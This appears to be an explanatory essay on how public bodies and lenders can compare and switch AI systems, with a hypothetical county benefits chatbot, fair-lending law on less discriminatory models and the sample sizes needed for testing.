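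These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from August 2028. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, but a chatbot that only explains the benefit rules may fall outside it.

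In its February 2025 AI playbook, the UK government tells departments to use the right tool for the job, which may not be AI, and to plan for closing a system down. This is sensible advice for a first purchase, but the playbook does not set out how to compare a failed system with its possible replacements.

The newest commitments come from developers. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The companies will also adopt internal controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that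 the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Audits could help buyers if auditors ran the same tests on every company's models and published the results. Audits could also make scrutiny more unequal by exposing faults in six companies' models while smaller and foreign rivals went unaudited. An auditor who checks a model won't find out whether a particular deployer's chatbot gives correct advice about local rules.

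### The search for a less discriminatory model

Before the federal regulator changed its rules in 2026, American lending law came closer to requiring lenders to compare models. For almost 50 years, those rules included an "effects test". Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the test prohibited neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group, such as women or Black applicants, even if nobody intended the harm. A lender could defend such a practice if it met a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory alternative could reasonably have met.

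Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that a less discriminatory alternative to an algorithm almost always exists, because many models can be equally accurate overall while making different mistakes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and half of each group would repay it. If one model's only mistakes are rejecting 10 men and 10 women who would repay, and another's are rejecting 20 women who would repay, both are 90% accurate, but the first approves 40 men and 40 women while the second approves 50 men and 30 women.

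| | Men approved | Women approved | Correct decisions, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 160 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 160 |

Model A approves 20 men who would default and rejects 20 women who would repay. Model B makes the same number of mistakes but spreads them evenly between men and women. A lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer B and might never discover that B exists.

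*Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a report from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, describes examinations of credit card lenders whose models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners used free software to build alternative versions of the lenders' models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found a version that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well as the original. They told the lenders to search for alternatives themselves, write down the business need each model served, and record why they chose the model they did.

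In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the effects test because it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. Venable reports that the bureau had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in court, arguing that Congress modelled the Act on a 1971 Supreme Court decision about the effects of employment tests and rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. Two of the four plaintiffs sell fair-lending analysis and say they have lost work because of the rule.

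Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend it. Both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The case may eventually reach the Supreme Court, where Consumer Finance Monitor says the CFPB could well win. For now, federal lending rules do not require lenders to search for a less discriminatory model.

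Some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, still have their own rules (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*). New Jersey usually requires the person complaining to show that a better alternative exists, but the rules it adopted in December 2025 for housing and housing finance require the lender or landlord to prove that none does. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the state justified this partly on the grounds that claimants lack insight into the automated tools that lenders increasingly use.

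Black and colleagues similarly argue that the duty should fall on whoever builds or uses the model. Developers already try many versions while looking for the most accurate one, so measuring disparities at the same time adds little work. An applicant who was refused a loan lacks the data and means to build a rival model. The same reasoning applies to a failed chatbot, because the people it harmed can't test its replacement before the deployer switches.

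The search for a less discriminatory model is too narrow a comparison for a deployer, because it covers one kind of harm and usually compares versions of the same lender's model. A lender that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the smallest disparity will also tend to pick one that did well partly by chance, so it should confirm the result on applicants it did not use in the search.

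### A benefits office with a faulty chatbot

A deployer can do more than the rules require. The procedure below adapts the chemical framework to AI, but no published study appears to have tested whether it reduces harm when deployers switch systems. The office and all its figures are hypothetical.

A county benefits office has a chatbot that answers 2,000 questions a week, 400 of them about earnings. The chatbot told several people they did not have to report wages from a part-time job, and the office later demanded the overpayments back. A local radio station reports the story, and the next morning a rival vendor offers a replacement.

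The office first contains the harm, which it can do without choosing a replacement. It stops the chatbot from answering questions about earnings and sends those questions to its staff, who can take 500 a week. Turning off the whole chatbot would leave 1,500 people a week without an answer. The office also saves the chatbot's logs, looks for others who received the same advice and writes to them.

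Next, the office writes down that it needs a way for claimants to learn what they must do and by when, and to reach a person if the answer depends on their case. "A better chatbot" would have been too narrow, because it rules out having staff answer questions. The office also sets its decision rules before it sees any results. It will count an answer as harmful if it could cost someone money or make them miss a deadline, and it will rank the options by the number of harmful answers per week. It won't use any option for a kind of question that nobody has tested it on.

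The office then lists its options. The old chatbot's vendor offers a repaired version, and the rival offers its own product. Staff could take over more of the work, or the office could offer no service and leave claimants to rely on its letters and website. Someone suggests a page of fixed answers, but it would cover only a few common questions, so the office drops the idea and records why.

To compare the options, the office takes 1,200 real questions from the logs and removes the names. Half are about earnings and half cover everything else, including appeals, housing costs and people who have run out of money for food. Caseworkers agree on the correct answers beforehand and then mark the responses without knowing where each came from. The office doesn't show the questions to either vendor, so neither can prepare for them.

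The office can give people the same test. Colleagues phone the staff with the questions. Volunteer claimants try to answer them using only the letters and website, to show what would happen with no service. The office also holds some longer conversations with each chatbot, because a fault may appear only after many messages.

### How many questions to ask

The office chose 600 questions on each group of subjects because, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, 598 answers without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5%. This test is demanding, since even a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 598 answers. A buyer can allow for a failure or two by asking more questions.

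| Failures allowed | Answers needed to show a rate below 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 598 |
| 1 | 947 |
| 2 | 1,258 |

The buyer has to choose a row before testing starts. A buyer who plans for 598 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 947 has given the system two chances to pass, so a pass no longer gives 95% confidence.

Finding out which of two systems is better can take many more questions. If their failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each answers a separate set of questions, the number each must answer is roughly

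*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 comes from two choices about acceptable error. The test should wrongly find a difference only 5% of the time when the systems are equally good, and it should detect a difference of the stated size 80% of the time (80% power).

| Failure rates to tell apart | Questions for each system |
|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
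| 1% and 4% | 420 |
| 1% and 10% | 100 |

The last two rows show that even a small buyer can usually detect a much worse replacement with a modest test, and that is the kind of replacement a buyer most needs to avoid. Buyers need thousands of questions only to distinguish between two systems that are both fairly good.

Putting the same questions to both systems can reduce the number further. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better, so only the rest matter. If *b* is the share of questions that only the first system gets wrong, and *c* the share that only the second gets wrong, the number needed is roughly

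*n* = 7.85 × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)².

How much this saves depends on how many failures the systems share. The table assumes true failure rates of 0.5% and 1%.

| Failures of the better system that the worse one shares | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Only those expected by chance | 4,700 |
| Half | 3,100 |
| All | 1,600 |

Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so a paired test will usually save some work. An office can't know how much until it has tried some questions on both systems.

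All these figures depend on each question being an independent trial. Asking about the same rule in 50 slightly different ways gives much less information than asking about 50 rules.

### Reading the results

The old chatbot's errors on earnings questions look alarming, as the office expected. The last column below is based on the 400 questions a week about earnings and the 1,600 about other subjects.

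| Option | Harmful answers on earnings, of 600 | Harmful answers on other subjects, of 600 | Expected harmful answers a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Repaired version | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Rival | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| Staff, if they could answer everything | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| No service | 90 | 72 | 252 |

The rival made no errors on the fault reported in the news. If the office had tested only for that fault, it would have bought the rival, a regrettable substitution that would have raised harmful answers from 36 a week to 64. The difference between 24 errors and 6 on other subjects is unlikely to be due to chance.

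The emergency arrangement, in which staff answer questions about earnings and the old chatbot answers the rest, is quite good. The office can expect 20 harmful answers a week under it (4 from staff and 16 from the chatbot). The repaired version would reduce that to 18, but the difference is too small for this test to establish. The main reason to adopt it is therefore that staff would no longer have to answer 400 questions a week.

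Using the rival only for questions about earnings and the old chatbot for everything else would produce 16 harmful answers. But two chatbots are harder to maintain than one, and a system that sorts the questions could send some to the wrong chatbot. The office decides that a reduction of two harmful answers, which may not be real, doesn't justify the extra work and risk.

Counting harmful answers gives each one the same weight, but a missed appeal deadline could cost someone a year's income, while another mistake might cost $20. The office should therefore check whether one option makes more of the expensive mistakes, which it could do by weighting each mistake by a rough estimate of the money at stake.

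No caseworker was free to mark answers in Spanish, so the office records the Spanish result as unknown for both new chatbots. The rival's vendor says its Spanish version is just as good, but that is not a test result. Under the office's rule, the repaired version can answer only in English for now, and Spanish speakers keep the emergency arrangement until someone has marked a Spanish test.

### Switching in stages

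The repaired version first runs alongside the emergency arrangement for two weeks. It drafts an answer to every live question in English, but claimants see only the emergency arrangement's answers. Because there are thousands of pairs of answers, staff check only those that disagree, plus a random sample of those that agree, in case both answers are wrong. Live questions may also reveal subjects missing from the logs, such as a new benefit.

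The office then gives the repaired version 200 questions in its first week and checks every answer. At the rate found in the test, it expects about two harmful answers, and it has decided in advance to go back if it finds six or more. If the true failure rate matches the rate in the test, the office has only about a 1% chance of going back by mistake. If the true rate is 4%, it has an 81% chance of catching the problem that week.

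Going back means returning to the emergency arrangement, because the old chatbot alone would give the bad advice about earnings again. The office therefore keeps the old version available and makes sure staff still have time for 400 questions a week. Before the first stage, it should have secured access to the old version in its contract and the staff time in its staffing plan.

A small first stage is likely to miss rare faults. A fault that affects one question in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among 200 answers, but an 86% chance among 2,000. The office therefore keeps checking a random sample of answers after the repaired version takes over, and asks staff to report any case in which a claimant seems to have received bad advice.

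Three months later, the office compares the results with its predictions. It repeats the test after each update, with some new questions in case the vendor has learned the old ones. If the repaired version has done worse than predicted, the office can go back to its results for the other options, although those may be out of date.

### Cost, delay and vendors

Testing five options on 1,200 questions each produces 6,000 answers. At two minutes an answer, marking them takes 200 hours, or five weeks for one full-time caseworker, and many small offices couldn't spare someone for that long.

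Offices that apply the same benefit rules could share the work. If 20 offices split the marking, each would spend 10 hours on it. M-25-22 describes a planned online collection of tools and resources for buying AI, but only federal agencies can use it. The memo protects an agency's right to share test results internally, but not with other agencies. Local offices would need contracts that let them show results to one another.

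Shared testing has its own drawbacks. If every office buys the product with the best score, one undiscovered fault will affect all of them at once. Each office would also have to test the product with questions about its local rules. A common set of questions is more likely to leak to vendors, so whoever runs the test should replace some of the questions each time.

Small buyers can also do less. The CFPB told lenders to make their searches "commensurate with the entity's size and risk profile", and the same principle would suit AI buyers. A library choosing a chatbot to give its opening hours might ask 50 questions in an afternoon. A benefits office should do more, because its mistakes can leave people without money for rent.

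A more serious objection is that people are harmed while the office runs its tests. In this example, keeping the old chatbot unchanged for five weeks would produce 180 harmful answers, switching to the rival at once would produce 320, and the emergency arrangement produces 100. But the emergency arrangement does better than switching only because the rival is bad. If the rival gave only 8 harmful answers a week, testing first would lead to 60 more harmful answers than switching immediately.

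The office couldn't have known which kind of rival it faced, and containing the harm let it find out more safely. A deployer can do this only if it has staff or some other safe way to fill the gap. Without either, it may be right to switch after a much shorter test, such as the 100 questions that would usually expose a replacement with a 10% failure rate.

Deployers can avoid most of the delay in switching by approving an alternative before they need it. A state could test several chatbots each year and publish a list of those that passed, with the subjects and languages the test covered. An office whose chatbot failed could then move to one on the list within days. Approval should apply to a particular version and end when the vendor changes it substantially, or offices would trust versions that nobody had tested.

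Vendors could also use the procedure to keep their customers. The old chatbot's vendor might dispute every marked answer, promise a better fix next month or make it hard to export the office's data. If a rule barred switching without a full comparison, the vendor would have a reason to prolong the comparison.

A deadline would help, provided that missing it doesn't benefit the old vendor. The office could decide that if the comparison isn't finished in six weeks, the old chatbot will stay off for earnings questions and its vendor will lose part of its fee. The repaired version should have to pass the same test as the rival, because a vendor's claim to have fixed a fault is no better evidence than a rival's claim never to have had it.

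Buyers have the most power to insist on terms for testing and switching before they sign. M-25-22 requires federal contracts to give agencies enough access and time for independent tests, and to protect them from switching becoming too expensive. A small office that cannot negotiate such terms alone could join other buyers in asking for them. If a vendor still refuses to let anyone test its product, as Thomson Reuters did at first with its legal research tool, the office should record the result as unknown and prefer a product it can test.
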